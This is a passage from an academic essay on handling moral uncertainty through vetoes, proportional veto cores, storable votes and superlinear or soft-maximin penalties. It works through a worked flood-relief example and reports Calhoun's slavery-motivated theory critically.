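John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice president, wanted vetoes for a society with that kind of division in order to defend slavery. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?*, he meant the South to use his theory to protect slavery from the more populous North. An essay from the Online Library of Liberty (2021) says he is remembered for two contributions, the theory of the concurrent majority and his "full-throated defense of racial slavery".

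In his posthumous *Disquisition on Government*, collected in *Union and Liberty*, Calhoun starts from the premise that people feel what affects them directly more strongly than what affects others. Those who govern, including a majority, will therefore tend to exploit those who do not. Even a tax that falls equally on everyone divides a community into people who pay more than they get back and people who pay less. Elections may change which group governs, but the new majority will also be tempted to exploit the minority.

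Calhoun thought a written constitution would not be enough to protect the minority. The majority has no need of limits on its power, he argued, so it will read them loosely, and the minority cannot enforce a stricter reading. Separating the branches of government does not help if the same majority controls all of them. His remedy was to take the opinion of each major interest separately and require the consent of every one. He called this the concurrent majority, as opposed to the numerical majority. He described each interest's veto as a "mutual negative" and believed that a government without it has no real constitution.

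Calhoun answered the worry about paralysis by arguing that deadlock would itself bring agreement. If the interests cannot agree, government stops and anarchy follows, which he considered the greatest of all evils, so each interest has a strong reason to compromise. Under a numerical majority, the losers can only submit or resort to force. He may be right when everyone suffers badly from deadlock, but a group that is content with the existing law can wait. Slaveholders wanted Congress to leave slavery alone, so they lost nothing when a bill was blocked. The argument is even weaker for moral theories, since the fear of anarchy cannot make a theory more flexible.

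Calhoun's scheme also depends on who counts as an interest. Enslaved people, whom the law of slavery affected most, would have had no veto and no vote. Calhoun claimed that each person could trust the majority of their own section because its members all wanted the same things from government. That was plainly untrue of slaveholders and the people they enslaved. He rejected the belief that all men are born free and equal, and he called liberty "a reward to be earned". Ross Lence, who edited the collection, asks who would decide which groups deserve a veto, and what would protect a minority inside a state from that state's majority. Calhoun's purpose does not refute his general point that majorities can exploit minorities, but it shows that a veto can protect one group's power over another.

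### Laws that no reasonable person rejects

Public reason liberalism gives the veto to individuals instead of interests. It holds that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. John Rawls and Gerald Gaus are two of its best-known proponents. In Gaus's version, a law fails if any reasonable person has sufficient reason to reject it. The veto is hypothetical because it depends on people's reasons, not their votes. This makes it a closer model for moral theories than Wicksell's parliament, because nobody can gain by pretending to object.

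*Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt 2024) sets out the main versions of the case for giving everyone a veto. Some public reason liberals think it is disrespectful or authoritarian to force people to obey laws they have good reason to reject. Others think such laws damage social trust, or are less stable and provoke more resistance. Critics reply that reasonable people disagree about these moral claims too.

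Public reason liberals also disagree about which reasons count. Consensus liberals consider only reasons that all reasonable people share. Convergence liberals such as Gaus let people object for reasons of their own, including religious ones. Barrett and Schmidt think that moral uncertainty favours the convergence view. They argue that ignoring a reason merely because others reject it amounts to having zero credence in it.

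An obvious objection is that no law would survive so many vetoes. Public reason liberals do not want to abolish government, so they allow for some laws in two ways. One is to define "reasonable" more narrowly, for instance to include only people who accept basic liberal values. The other is to lower the standard a law has to meet. A law may only need to be better than having no law on the matter, or be something people can live with, even if it is no one's favourite.

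In the flood example, the choice between these standards matters a great deal. Suppose each theory has a reasonable supporter in the town. Everyone could probably live with Q, which scores no lower than −1 under any theory. But Liberty's supporter would not think Q better than nothing, because leaving things as they are scores 0 under Liberty. The existing powers of compulsory purchase might also fail that test, since the same person would much prefer to abolish them. Applying the test strictly could therefore lead the council to choose S, which has the lowest expected choiceworthiness of the five options. The principle forbids the government to enforce laws that fail the test but never requires it to enforce laws that pass, so Priority's supporter cannot use the principle to demand help for flooded families.

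### Taking the safer side

Tutiorism, a doctrine in Catholic moral theology, came closest to giving every serious moral opinion a veto. Named from the Latin *tutior*, "safer", it holds that a person who doubts whether an act is permissible must avoid it. The Jansenists held its absolute form. The reasoning resembles ordinary caution about physical danger. A hunter who cannot tell whether a shape in the bushes is a deer or a person should not shoot, even if it is probably a deer. Similarly, someone who can avoid any risk of sin by holding back seems to have no excuse for taking it.

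Its main rival was probabilism, which the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina stated in 1577 and many Jesuits later adopted. Probabilists allowed a person to act on an opinion with solid support, even if the opposite opinion was more probable. An opinion was "probable" if good arguments or respected authorities supported it, so two conflicting opinions could both be probable. Probabilists usually argued that a doubtful law does not bind. They thought one serious opinion was enough to permit an act, whereas tutiorists thought it was enough to forbid one. In the flood example, support under Welfare would be enough to permit P, and support under Liberty would be enough to permit S.

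Probabilists made exceptions, notably when an action put another person's life or established rights at risk, so they too would have told the hunter not to shoot. A probabilist on the council might refuse to evict the families for the same reason. So even the more permissive school had something like a veto against serious harm to others.

The Catholic Church rejected both extremes. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that even a slight probability makes an act prudent. In 1690, under Pope Alexander VIII, the Holy Office condemned the opposite claim, that one may not follow a probable opinion, even the most probable one. The 1690 ruling barred Catholics from holding absolute tutiorism, but not every milder preference for the safer side.

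Someone who does not accept the Church's authority still has a reason to doubt the absolute form. The absolute form is most plausible when there is a safe option, which is usually not to act. The hunter can lower his gun, but the council has no safe option. Leaving things as they are scores −2 under Welfare and −3 under Priority, and may wrong the people whose homes will flood.

### When the stakes are high enough to override a veto

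Rawls and Gaus both hint at an argument from moral uncertainty that closely resembles tutiorism. Suppose that for any proposed law, at least one reasonable person is right about whether it is justified. Then a government that enforces only laws no reasonable person rejects will never enforce an unjustified one. Barrett and Schmidt reply that this argument leaves out the risk of failing to enforce a justified law, and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

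Defenders of the veto look for reasons to think that enforcing a contested law is usually a more serious risk than not enforcing it. If a reasonable person rejects a law, she has a fair chance of being right. Public reason liberals may also be right that it is wrong to override her, and no plausible theory treats her objection as a point in the law's favour. Many theories require a special justification for coercion, but none requires one for refraining from it. These reasons are stronger if the standard for an acceptable law is low, because fewer laws then fail it, and those that do are seriously wrong in somebody's view.

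Barrett and Schmidt illustrate the low standard with two people and three possible laws. Both people think that having no law would be disastrous and that Law 1 would be acceptable. Each of the other two laws is great according to one person and disastrous according to the other. If a law had to be everyone's first choice, the government could enforce none of them, with disastrous results. Under the lower standard, it may enforce Law 1. Someone with about 50% credence in each person's view would probably also choose Law 1 by maximising expected choiceworthiness. Law 1 plays the same role as Q, so the veto and the average lead to the same choice in this case.

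A strict rule could be worth having even if it sometimes gave the wrong answer. For example, a government might do best never to torture anyone, even if torture would be justified in some extremely rare case, because the risk of unjustified torture is much greater. Barrett and Schmidt ask whether the same is true of a strict rule against laws that some reasonable person rejects. They conclude that it is not, because the exceptions are neither rare nor minor.

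The main example against a universal veto is a tax on meat that would greatly reduce animal suffering. Some reasonable people think that animals have no moral status and find the tax intolerably moralising. Under a strict veto rule, their objection blocks it. Yet factory farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, so even someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that this is wrong should regard it as disastrous in expectation. Lowering the standard a law must meet does not solve the problem, since a sufficiently restrictive law would fail any standard and might still prevent enough suffering to be worth enforcing. Similar cases arise over people in other countries and future generations. A veto is especially dangerous when people disagree about whether those at risk count morally at all, because anyone who denies that they count can block their protection.

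Barrett and Schmidt do not favour classing people as unreasonable for being certain that animals do not matter, since that view has serious academic defenders and may have a significant chance of being right. They also do not want to count people as reasonable only if they are uncertain and take stakes into account. Many people seem to follow their favourite theory without doing so, and a principle that excluded them would no longer protect the public much.

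Barrett and Schmidt prefer to weaken the principle. A reasonable objection then counts as a weighty reason against enforcing a law, but other reasons can outweigh it when the stakes are high. The objection counts for more if more people share it or hold it more strongly. In the flood example, suppose the council deducts 0.1 points from an option for each point its score under Liberty is below zero. P falls from 3.28 to 2.38 and Q from 2.84 to 2.74, so the council chooses Q. But if the dam did slightly more good, scoring 11 under Welfare instead of 10, P would have 2.90 after the deduction and win again. The size of the deduction is invented for this example, and they do not say how large it should be.

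Barrett and Schmidt's conclusion also depends partly on their method. They assume that governments should maximise expected choiceworthiness, and with ordinary finite scores a large enough benefit can outweigh any objection. Somebody who rejects averaging because it allows the council to choose P will not accept that assumption, and Barrett and Schmidt suggest testing the argument with bargaining theories instead. The meat tax is a problem for the strict veto even without averaging, because blocking the tax may itself be a grave wrong.

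## The case for a limited number of vetoes

An absolute veto can be used any number of times, so the council needs a cut-off to avoid vetoing every option that scores badly under some theory. In the flood example, a cut-off of −1 eliminated every option. A veto budget, which is a fixed number of vetoes, can limit vetoes without a cut-off. If Liberty has only one veto, the council will use it on P, the compulsory relocation, which scores −9 under Liberty. That leaves no Liberty veto for Q, the voluntary buy-outs, which scores only slightly badly under that theory. The council can also set the number of vetoes low enough to guarantee that some option survives.

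A budget can cover the options in a single decision or a whole series of decisions. Most of the theory concerns single decisions.

### Striking options in turn

The economist Dennis Mueller proposed voting by veto in 1978 to protect individuals from unfair treatment when a group chooses a public good. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes the procedure. Each voter submits a proposal and the group adds the status quo, so there is one more option than there are voters. The voters then take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. The one option left can't be any voter's least favourite, so proposers have a reason to think about everyone else.

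The result can depend on who goes first. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between an Indian restaurant, a Thai restaurant and a burger bar. Ann likes the Indian restaurant best, Ben likes the Thai restaurant best, and both like the burger bar least. If both are honest, whoever goes first strikes the burger bar and the other then strikes the first person's favourite, so going second is better. But if Ann goes first, she can strike the Thai restaurant and rely on Ben to strike the burger bar, leaving the Indian restaurant.

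Ianovski and Kondratev report that honest striking leads to the same option as some equilibrium between strategic voters, and they conclude that equally sophisticated voters can be expected to choose that option. Ann's trick shows that honest and strategic striking can't give the same result for every fixed order. When she goes first, they lead to the Thai restaurant if both voters are honest and to the Indian one if they are strategic. Honest striking would also have led to the Indian restaurant if Ben had gone first. In each case, neither of them has to eat at the burger bar. Moral theories can't vote strategically, but the order in which they strike could still affect the result.

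Mueller's procedure also gives every voter one veto. Applied here, it would give Welfare and Liberty one veto each, despite their credences of 52% and 24%, and the three theories' vetoes would leave two of the five options.

### Vetoes in proportion to credence

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin extended the idea from individuals to coalitions. If a coalition has a share α of the votes and there are m options, it can veto

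⌈αm⌉ − 1

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is the largest whole number strictly below αm. With credences as votes, the council gets the following:

| Coalition | Credence | Credence × 5 options | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 52% | 2.6 | 2 |
| Priority | 24% | 1.2 | 1 |
| Liberty | 24% | 1.2 | 1 |
| Welfare and Priority | 76% | 3.8 | 3 |
| Welfare and Liberty | 76% | 3.8 | 3 |
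| Priority and Liberty | 48% | 2.4 | 2 |
| All three | 100% | 5.0 | 4 |

Suppose first that the council strikes options in turn, with two vetoes for Welfare and one each for Priority and Liberty. All twelve possible orders leave Q. Liberty's veto always removes P, because P is last under Liberty and no other veto ever falls on it. The first of the other three vetoes removes S, the abolition of compulsory purchase, which is last under both Welfare and Priority. If that was Priority's veto, Welfare's two remove R, the compulsory levy, and N, the status quo. If it was one of Welfare's, Welfare's other veto removes R and Priority's removes N.

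Moulin's definition does not require voters to veto in a particular order. With m options, a coalition with v vetoes blocks an option if all its members prefer the same m − v or more options to it. The coalition could then veto everything else and be sure of a better result. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition can block.

In the flood example, Welfare has two vetoes, enough to block any option it ranks below three others, so it can block S and R by itself. Liberty blocks P, which it ranks below all four other options. No single theory can block N, but Welfare and Priority can do so together because they have three vetoes between them and both rank P and Q above N. Only Q remains in the core. Welfare ranks only P above it, Priority only R, and Liberty only S and N. No two theories share an option they rank above Q, and none has enough vetoes to block Q by itself.

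The core depends only on credences and rankings, so multiplying all of Liberty's scores by ten would not give it another veto. In the earlier case, a theory with 1% credence on which damming a river is sacrilege could stop the dam on its own under expected choiceworthiness. Here its share of five options is 0.05, which gives it no veto. But the protection for larger minorities ends abruptly. With five options, a theory needs more than 20% credence to block the option it ranks last. If the council's credence in Liberty fell to 20% and its credence in Welfare rose to 56%, P would return to the core, although the dam would be just as wrong under Liberty as before.

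### Why something always survives

Moulin proved that the core is never empty. Ianovski and Kondratev give a short argument for this using a rule they call veto by consumption. Under this rule, the options are like cakes of the same size. All voters eat at the same speed, each starting with the option they like least and moving on to the next worst when it is gone. The last option to be finished wins.

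No coalition can block this winner, so it is always in the core. Suppose a coalition with a share α of the votes could block it. Then fewer than αm options would lie outside the set that all its members prefer to the winner. While the winner remains, each member eats only options they like no better than the winner, so the coalition eats only from outside that set. But by the end it has eaten αm options, which is impossible because fewer than αm were outside the set.

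The formula's rounding prevents the theories from vetoing every option. Suppose the council has equal credence in three theories and is choosing among three options, each ranked last by a different theory. Each theory's share is exactly one option, and the formula gives it no veto. If each theory had one veto, together they could eliminate all three options. Moulin also showed that no rule that gives equal power to coalitions of equal size can leave fewer options than the proportional core and still guarantee that at least one remains. In that sense, the proportional core allows as much veto power as possible without risking that no option is left.

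A limit on vetoes guarantees that some option survives, but that option may still be intolerable. In the case of the three equal theories, all three options stay in the core, even if each is an atrocity according to one of the theories. An absolute veto would have ruled them all out. Someone who thinks that certain acts are never permissible will not be satisfied with a rule that never allows enough vetoes to exclude every option, even when all of them are terrible.

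### Computing the core and choosing from it

The council has only seven coalitions to check, but the number roughly doubles with each new voter. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid checking them all by solving a network flow problem for each option. Their method's running time grows only polynomially with the number of voters and options.

A simplified version of the test can be done by hand. Each theory gets veto units equal to its credence times the number of options, and each option can take at most one unit in total. An option is in the core if all the units can be placed so that each theory's units go only to options it ranks no higher than the one being tested. P fails because Liberty has 1.2 units and ranks P last, so its units can go only to P, which can't take them all. For Q, Liberty's units can be split into one on P and 0.2 on Q, Priority's into one on S and 0.2 on N, and Welfare's into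 one on R and 0.8 each on N and Q. This places every unit without exceeding any option's limit, so Q passes.

The core usually contains more than one option. Ianovski and Kondratev find that, with few options, many voters and random rankings, it contains half of the options on average. When the core contains several options, the decision-maker needs a second rule. One such rule selects the option in the core with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Another is veto by consumption, which nearly always produces a single winner when there are many voters. With eating speeds proportional to credence, veto by consumption also selects Q.

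Veto by consumption, however, can make a winning option lose when a voter who ranks it first joins. *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) gives an example in which two voters rank eleven options in exactly opposite orders and the middle one wins, but it loses once a third voter joins who ranks it first. A decision-maker who gives some credence to a new theory could therefore make the option that theory ranks first lose. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord rejected some head-to-head rules for a similar reason. The core itself does not have this fault, since an option in the core stays there when someone who ranks it first joins.

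Kondratev and Ianovski also mention studies that used the core to choose a site for a wind farm and to compare plans for spent nuclear fuel. The "voters" in such studies are weighted criteria, like cost or landscape. This resembles a person weighing several moral theories more closely than an election does.

### Views divided into several versions

Splitting one view into several versions gains it extra vetoes under rules that give each theory one veto, and puts it at a disadvantage under My Favourite Theory. Moulin's use of coalitions avoids both problems when the versions agree. Suppose the council splits its 24% credence in Liberty equally among three theories of property that rank the options alike. Each has 8%, or 0.4 of an option, which is too little for a veto. Together they still have 24% and one veto, and all three rank P last, so P remains blocked. Similarly, three versions of Welfare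 with about 17% each would have no vetoes separately but would keep Welfare's two as a coalition.

To block P, the versions only have to agree that the other four options are better. But the protection fails if half of Liberty's credence goes to a version that considers the levy (R) even worse than the relocation (P). That version prefers only three options to P, and the other version has just 12% credence, so they cannot block P even together. P returns to the core, although both versions rank it among their two worst options. They would need more than 40% credence to rule out both P and R.

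Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, recognise a similar problem in their own measure of minority protection. They say that the measure applies only to groups whose members all rank the same options at the bottom, in any order, and that real minorities are rarely so united. They leave a measure for looser groups to future work.

### Copied and hopeless options

The core is more vulnerable to changes in the list of options. Suppose the engineers draw up three versions of P with slightly different routes for the dam, and all the theories agree on which version is best. There are now seven options. Liberty's share of them is 1.68, so it still has only one veto. To veto all three versions, it would need more than three sevenths of the credence, or about 43%. Priority can't supply the missing vetoes, because it ranks the dam above both N and S. The best version of the dam therefore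 returns to the core, alongside Q. If the theories disagreed about the routes, at least one version would still return.

Choosing between the survivors by expected choiceworthiness selects the dam, by 3.28 to 2.84. Veto by consumption also selects the dam, even with only two versions of it. Much of the council's eating on behalf of Liberty and Priority goes to the inferior version, and its eating on behalf of Welfare finishes Q before the better version is gone.

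Hopeless options cause a related problem. Suppose someone adds a sixth option, demolishing the entire town, that ranks last under all three theories. Liberty still has one veto but would now need two to remove both the demolition and P, so P returns to the core. Kondratev and Ianovski prove that with enough such additions, the core expands to include every option that is not worse for everybody than some other option. Veto by consumption avoids this problem. All the voters eat the hopeless option together and then carry on as they would have without it, so the council still gets Q.

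In a committee, a proposal's supporters could exploit this by submitting it several times. A single decision-maker doesn't face this tactic but must still decide what counts as a separate option. Hopeless options are easy to delete, but copies are harder to merge because there is no clear point at which two routes for a dam become two different plans. My Favourite Theory has the same problem with counting theories, and using coalitions solves it for theories but not for options. The Borda rule is also sensitive to the list of options.

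### What minority protection costs the majority

Ianovski and Kondratev begin with 100 people, of whom 60 rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. The 40 can veto option a and the 60 can veto option c, so the core contains only b. They think whether b is a good result depends on the decision. If the options are presidents, 60% of the public would keep challenging b. If the options are meeting times, b lets nearly everyone attend. If the options are settlements of an armed conflict, choosing a probably wouldn't end the violence. Kondratev and Ianovski prove that any rule that always chooses from the core will sometimes reject an option that more than half of the voters rank first.

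Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, measure this conflict. For each rule, they calculate how large a group must be to guarantee that one of its favourite options wins, and how large it must be to keep out its least favourite ones. For five options, their formulas give these figures:

| Rule | Share needed to make a shared favourite win | Share needed to keep out a shared last choice |
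|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places wins) | over 50% | over 80% |
| Instant run-off | over 50% | over 50% |
| Borda | over 80% | over 50% |
| Proportional veto core | over 80% | over 20% |
| Fewest last places wins | no share short of 100% | over 20% |

Welfare, with 52%, can therefore secure the dam under plurality and instant run-off but not under the other three rules. Liberty, with 24%, can guarantee stopping it only under the last two. The veto core gives Liberty this power while leaving Welfare stronger than the rule in the bottom row does.

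Kondratev and Nesterov find that rules with more majority power usually also have more veto power. The two are related because blocking one's worst options is the same as ensuring that one of the others wins. Instant run-off ranks highest on both measures and plurality lowest. The veto core, Borda and Black's rule are exceptions that combine low majority power with high veto power. Black's rule chooses the option that beats every other head to head, or the Borda winner if there is no such option. Kondratev and Nesterov consider these three rules the best for protecting minorities.

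In the conference version of their paper, Kizilkaya and Kempe object that these measures miss much of the trade-off. Every rule that lets a simple majority force through one of its shared favourites scores best on both, so the measures can't be used to compare such rules. They instead study a family of rules with an adjustable level of protection.

The rule k-ApprovalVeto has two stages. Each voter approves their top k options, and an option's starting score is its number of approvals. Each voter then casts k vetoes, one at a time. Before each veto, any options with a score of zero are eliminated, and the veto then takes one point off the voter's least favourite remaining option. Whatever is left at the end wins, though the winner may depend on the order of the vetoes. When k equals the number of options, the possible winners are exactly the options in the proportional veto core.

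Kizilkaya and Kempe prove that if more than 1/k of the voters rank an option last, it can't win. They measure the cost to everyone else by metric distortion. This treats voters and options as points in space, with each voter preferring nearer options. The distortion is the largest possible ratio between the voters' total distance from the winner and their total distance from the best option. No rule that uses only rankings and avoids chance can guarantee a ratio below 3. With five options and the council's credences as votes, the rule works out as follows:

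| k | Possible winners in the flood example | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 3 |
| 2 | P or Q | 5 |
| 3 | P or Q | 7 |
| 4 | Q | 9 |
| 5 | Q | 9 |

The distortion figures are worst cases, and the usual loss can be much smaller. Moving from P to Q lowers the council's expected choiceworthiness by only 13%. Kizilkaya and Kempe do not know whether another rule could offer the same protection with a smaller loss.

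If the measure is the worst-off voter's distance from the result instead of the total distance, the worst-case ratio is 3 for every k. This is awkward for supporters of vetoes, because raising k makes it easier for a minority to keep out its last choice but does not improve the guarantee for the voter furthest from the result. A minority's last choice may be only slightly worse than its second-last, and rankings don't show how large the difference is.

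### Acceptable and unacceptable options

Some moral theories only sort options into permissible and impermissible, without ranking them. The corresponding election uses approval ballots, on which voters mark each option as acceptable or not. If these ballots are turned into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily, the only option in the veto core can be one that nobody approves. In *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) give an example in which three voters approve b and c, b and d, and c and d, respectively, and some ways of breaking the ties leave only a in the veto core.

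Halpern and colleagues therefore base veto power on flexibility, the share of the options that a voter approves. Suppose every member of a group approves at least a share s of the options, though not necessarily the same ones. The strongest possible guarantee is that at least one member approves the winner whenever the group includes more than 1 − s of all voters. Ordinary approval voting, in which the most approved option wins, gives this guarantee only to groups larger than 1/(1 + s). If members approve half of the options, the group must exceed two thirds of the electorate instead of one half. Halpern and colleagues construct a rule that gives more weight to flexible voters and achieves the strongest guarantee for every s at once.

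Under this rule, Liberty could be sure of blocking the dam only if it approved all four other options. Its 24% credence is above the 20% needed if it approved all four, but below the 40% needed if it approved only three. It would therefore have to approve the compulsory levy despite its score of −6. In an election, this requirement gives voters a reason to be open-minded. It is harder to justify for moral theories, since forbidding many acts does not make a theory less likely to be true.

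### One veto for several decisions

With only two options, the proportional principle gives minorities no veto. A coalition needs more than half of the votes to veto either option, so the core is the majority's choice. If the council had to choose between P and Q alone, it would build the dam and relocate the families. Many decisions are yes-or-no questions, and a minority can have a limited veto over them only if the veto budget covers a series of such decisions.

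Suppose Liberty's council has one veto to use on a series of proposals. Each proposal would do Liberty some harm between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and the council learns how much only when the proposal comes up. It wants to prevent as much harm as it can. How harmful must a proposal be to justify using the veto now?

If one more proposal is still to come, the council could use a saved veto on it and would prevent a harm of 5 on average. It should therefore veto the present proposal only if the harm is above 5. With two proposals to come, there is a 50% chance that the next one exceeds 5, in which case the council vetoes it and prevents 7.5 on average. Otherwise the council keeps the veto for the last proposal, where it is worth 5. The value of saving the veto is

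½ × 7.5 + ½ × 5 = 6.25.

With three to come, the next harm exceeds 6.25 with a probability of 37.5% and then averages 8.125, so the threshold is

0.375 × 8.125 + 0.625 × 6.25 ≈ 6.95.

If the threshold is t with n decisions still to come, it is 5 + t²/20 with n + 1 to come. With ten to come, it is about 8.6. The threshold follows from how many decisions remain, so the council does not have to choose a fixed cut-off for intolerable harm. The council also compares Liberty's scores only with one another, so it needs no assumption about how they compare with Welfare's.

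Even a council that follows this policy perfectly will sometimes regret it. With two proposals in total, there is a 12.5% chance that it vetoes the first and then faces a worse one that it cannot stop. The possibility of a rare catastrophe raises the threshold for using a veto. Suppose each later proposal has a 5% chance of doing a harm of 100 and is otherwise as before. With one proposal to come, the threshold rises from 5 to 9.75. With two to come, it is over 14, so no ordinary harm would justify a veto. The council must either let nearly every ordinary harm go ahead or risk facing a catastrophe with no vetoes left. An absolute veto avoids this problem, and a larger number of vetoes would ease it, but giving every theory more vetoes also increases the number of blocked proposals.

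In a committee, a chair who controls the agenda can also bait the minority into using its veto too early. Suppose the chair plans to introduce two proposals, which would do the minority harms of 6 and 9, in that order. If the minority knows only that one more proposal will follow and that all harms from 0 to 10 are equally likely, it expects a harm of 5 from the next proposal and vetoes the first. The chair then passes the second. If the minority knows the whole agenda, it saves its veto for the second proposal. Knowing the agenda therefore reduces its harm from 9 to 6, but the chair passes one proposal either way. Moral theories can't bait each other, but a developer who knew the council's policy could submit an offensive scheme first to draw the veto, and then submit the one he wanted.

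### Storable votes

A veto budget also takes no account of how much a veto lowers the other theories' scores. Suppose the council in the earlier example of the dam and the private garden follows Welfare except where it uses Liberty's single veto. It chooses between P and Q, then decides whether to seize the garden for a footpath. Liberty's score improves by 8 if the veto stops P and by 6 if it stops the seizure, so the council uses it on P. The total expected choiceworthiness of the two decisions is then 2.84 − 0.92 = 1.92, compared with 3.28 − 0.92 = 2.36 if there were no veto. Using the veto on the garden instead would have given 3.28, because little is at stake there under Welfare.

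Storable votes, a system associated with the economist Alessandra Casella, let voters concentrate their influence without giving anyone a veto. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella 2010) studies a simple version in which a committee votes on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Each member has one vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to add to any of them. The paper gives a condition under which this produces higher total welfare than simple majority voting when the order of proposals is set from outside the committee. It also examines what happens when a committee member controls the order, which is when the danger of baiting would arise.

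In the earlier committee with opposed blocs of three and two, both members of the smaller bloc can use their bonus votes on the same proposal, giving them four votes against the larger bloc's three. The smaller bloc then wins if the larger bloc saves its bonus votes for other proposals, ties if one member of the larger bloc uses a bonus vote, and loses if two or more do. The minority therefore tends to win when it cares a lot and the majority cares little.

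Casella tested this with Thomas Palfrey and Raymond Riezman in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2008). In their laboratory experiments, fixed minorities sometimes won, about as often as the theory predicted. The theory also predicted that total welfare would fall only slightly or even rise, and overall payoffs were close to that prediction. These results support using storable votes in committees of people. A person dividing credence among theories needs only the arithmetic, because there is no behaviour to predict.

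The council's decision on the garden depends on the size of the bonus. If the bonus doubles Liberty's votes from 24 to 48, Liberty still loses to Welfare's 52. If the bonus adds twice Liberty's ordinary votes, Liberty has 72 and the council leaves the garden alone, provided that Welfare's bonus goes to the dam, where Welfare has more at stake. Expected choiceworthiness recommends the same decisions on the garden and the dam. But the council also relocates the families by force, because Liberty does not have enough votes to prevent this when Welfare's bonus goes to the dam.

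## The case for penalising strongly negative scores

A veto stops the dam however much good it would do, and storable votes may fail to stop it. Under a superlinear penalty, the council still averages the scores, but it first transforms each one so that doubling a negative score more than doubles its weight against an option. A mild objection then lowers an option's average only slightly, while a grave one can lower it by more than any likely benefit could raise it. Barrett and Schmidt's deduction for reasonable objections is similar, but it grows only in proportion to the objection.

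For credences p₁, p₂, … and scores s₁(A), s₂(A), …, the council chooses the option with the highest value of

p₁ · f(s₁(A)) + p₂ · f(s₂(A)) + …

If f leaves every score unchanged, this is expected choiceworthiness. With a superlinear penalty, f falls faster the further a score drops below zero.

### The squared penalty

The simplest version sets f(x) = x for positive scores and f(x) = −x² for negative ones. The score of −9 under Liberty becomes −81, so P's total is 0.52 × 10 + 0.24 × 1 − 0.24 × 81 = −14.00.

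| Option | Plain average | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| P: compulsory relocation | 3.28 | −14.00 |
| Q: voluntary buy-outs | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| R: compulsory levy | −1.08 | −11.40 |
| N: leaving things as they are | −1.76 | −4.24 |
| S: abolishing compulsory purchase | −1.92 | −20.40 |

Q keeps its total because its only negative score is −1, which squaring doesn't affect. P falls from first place to fourth. N is penalised too, since it scores −2 under Welfare and −3 under Priority, so the council can't escape the penalty by doing nothing.

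The rule has no cut-off, but it acts more like a veto as scores become more negative. The next table shows how many points an option must gain under Welfare to offset a given harm under Liberty.

| Harm under Liberty | Gain needed, plain average | Gain needed, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 4.15 |
| 9 | 4.15 | 37.4 |

No option in the example scores more than 10 under Welfare. If 10 is the highest possible score, Welfare alone can never make up for a Liberty harm above about 4.7. In principle, a high enough Welfare score could still override the veto, because the dam would beat the buy-outs if it scored more than about 42.

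Protection also fades gradually as credence falls. If the other two credences keep their proportions, the plain average chooses P over Q whenever the council has less than about 28% credence in Liberty. The squared penalty does so only below about 3.7%. The proportional veto core, by contrast, stopped protecting Liberty against its last choice at 20%.

The penalty has two other advantages over a veto budget. Each option's total depends only on its own scores, so adding two more versions of the dam does not help it win. There is also always an option with the highest total, no matter how many theories assign strongly negative scores.

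But the penalty makes fanaticism worse. The theory that damming a river is a sacrilege, with 1% credence and a score of −1,000, took 10 points off the dam's score under the plain average. Under the squared penalty it takes off 10,000, and even with one-in-a-million credence it would take off 1 point. The usual remedies, capping or trimming the lowest scores, are awkward here because they limit the influence of very low scores, which the penalty is meant to increase.

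Squaring also reduces the weight of small harms, those that score between −1 and 0. A score of −0.1 becomes −0.01, a tenth of its ordinary weight, so the squared penalty protects people against these harms less than the plain average does.

### From the average to maximin

A smoother function avoids the problem with small harms. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed several such functions for artificial agents with more than one objective. Their most successful one combines a logarithm for gains with an exponential for losses:

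f(x) = ln(cx + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−cx) otherwise.

The number c sets the scale. With c = 1, a score of −1 becomes about −1.7, −3 becomes −19 and −9 becomes −8,102, while +10 becomes only 2.4. Smith and colleagues designed the function for values that mostly lie between −3 and 3, so c = 1/3 suits the council better. This gives totals of 0.54 for Q, −0.91 for N, −2.12 for R, −3.66 for S and −3.75 for P.

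They call their approach "soft maximin". A single family of exponential functions runs from the plain average to maximin, which considers only each option's lowest score:

f(x) = (1 − e^(−λx)) / λ.

When λ is close to zero, f(x) is almost exactly x, and the rule is the plain average. As λ grows, the lowest score comes to dominate. The results are easier to compare after converting each total back into an equivalent score, meaning the score that would be just as good if all three theories gave it. The formula is

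−(1/λ) · ln(p₁ · e^(−λs₁) + p₂ · e^(−λs₂) + …).

| Option | λ near 0 (average) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ without limit (maximin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.28 | 0.01 | −7.57 | −9 |
| Q | 2.84 | 2.52 | 0.37 | −1 |
| R | −1.08 | −2.21 | −4.68 | −6 |
| S | −1.92 | −3.39 | −5.41 | −6 |
| N | −1.76 | −1.82 | −2.19 | −3 |

Q overtakes P once λ passes about 0.016, so even a very slight bend in the line is enough to change the decision.

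The table also shows why maximin ignores credence. At λ = 1, P's equivalent score of −7.57 is almost exactly its score of −9 under Liberty plus ln(1/0.24), which is 1.43. Liberty's low credence therefore raises the dam's score by 1.43 points. In general it raises the score by ln(1/0.24)/λ, which approaches zero as λ grows, so someone who wants credence to matter has to choose a rule well short of maximin.

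### Experiments with learning agents

Smith and colleagues wanted an agent that could balance several human values, including the demands of different moral systems, without doing very badly on any of them. They tested their functions using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Each agent had a performance objective, such as finishing a task quickly, and a safety objective, such as leaving no damage behind.

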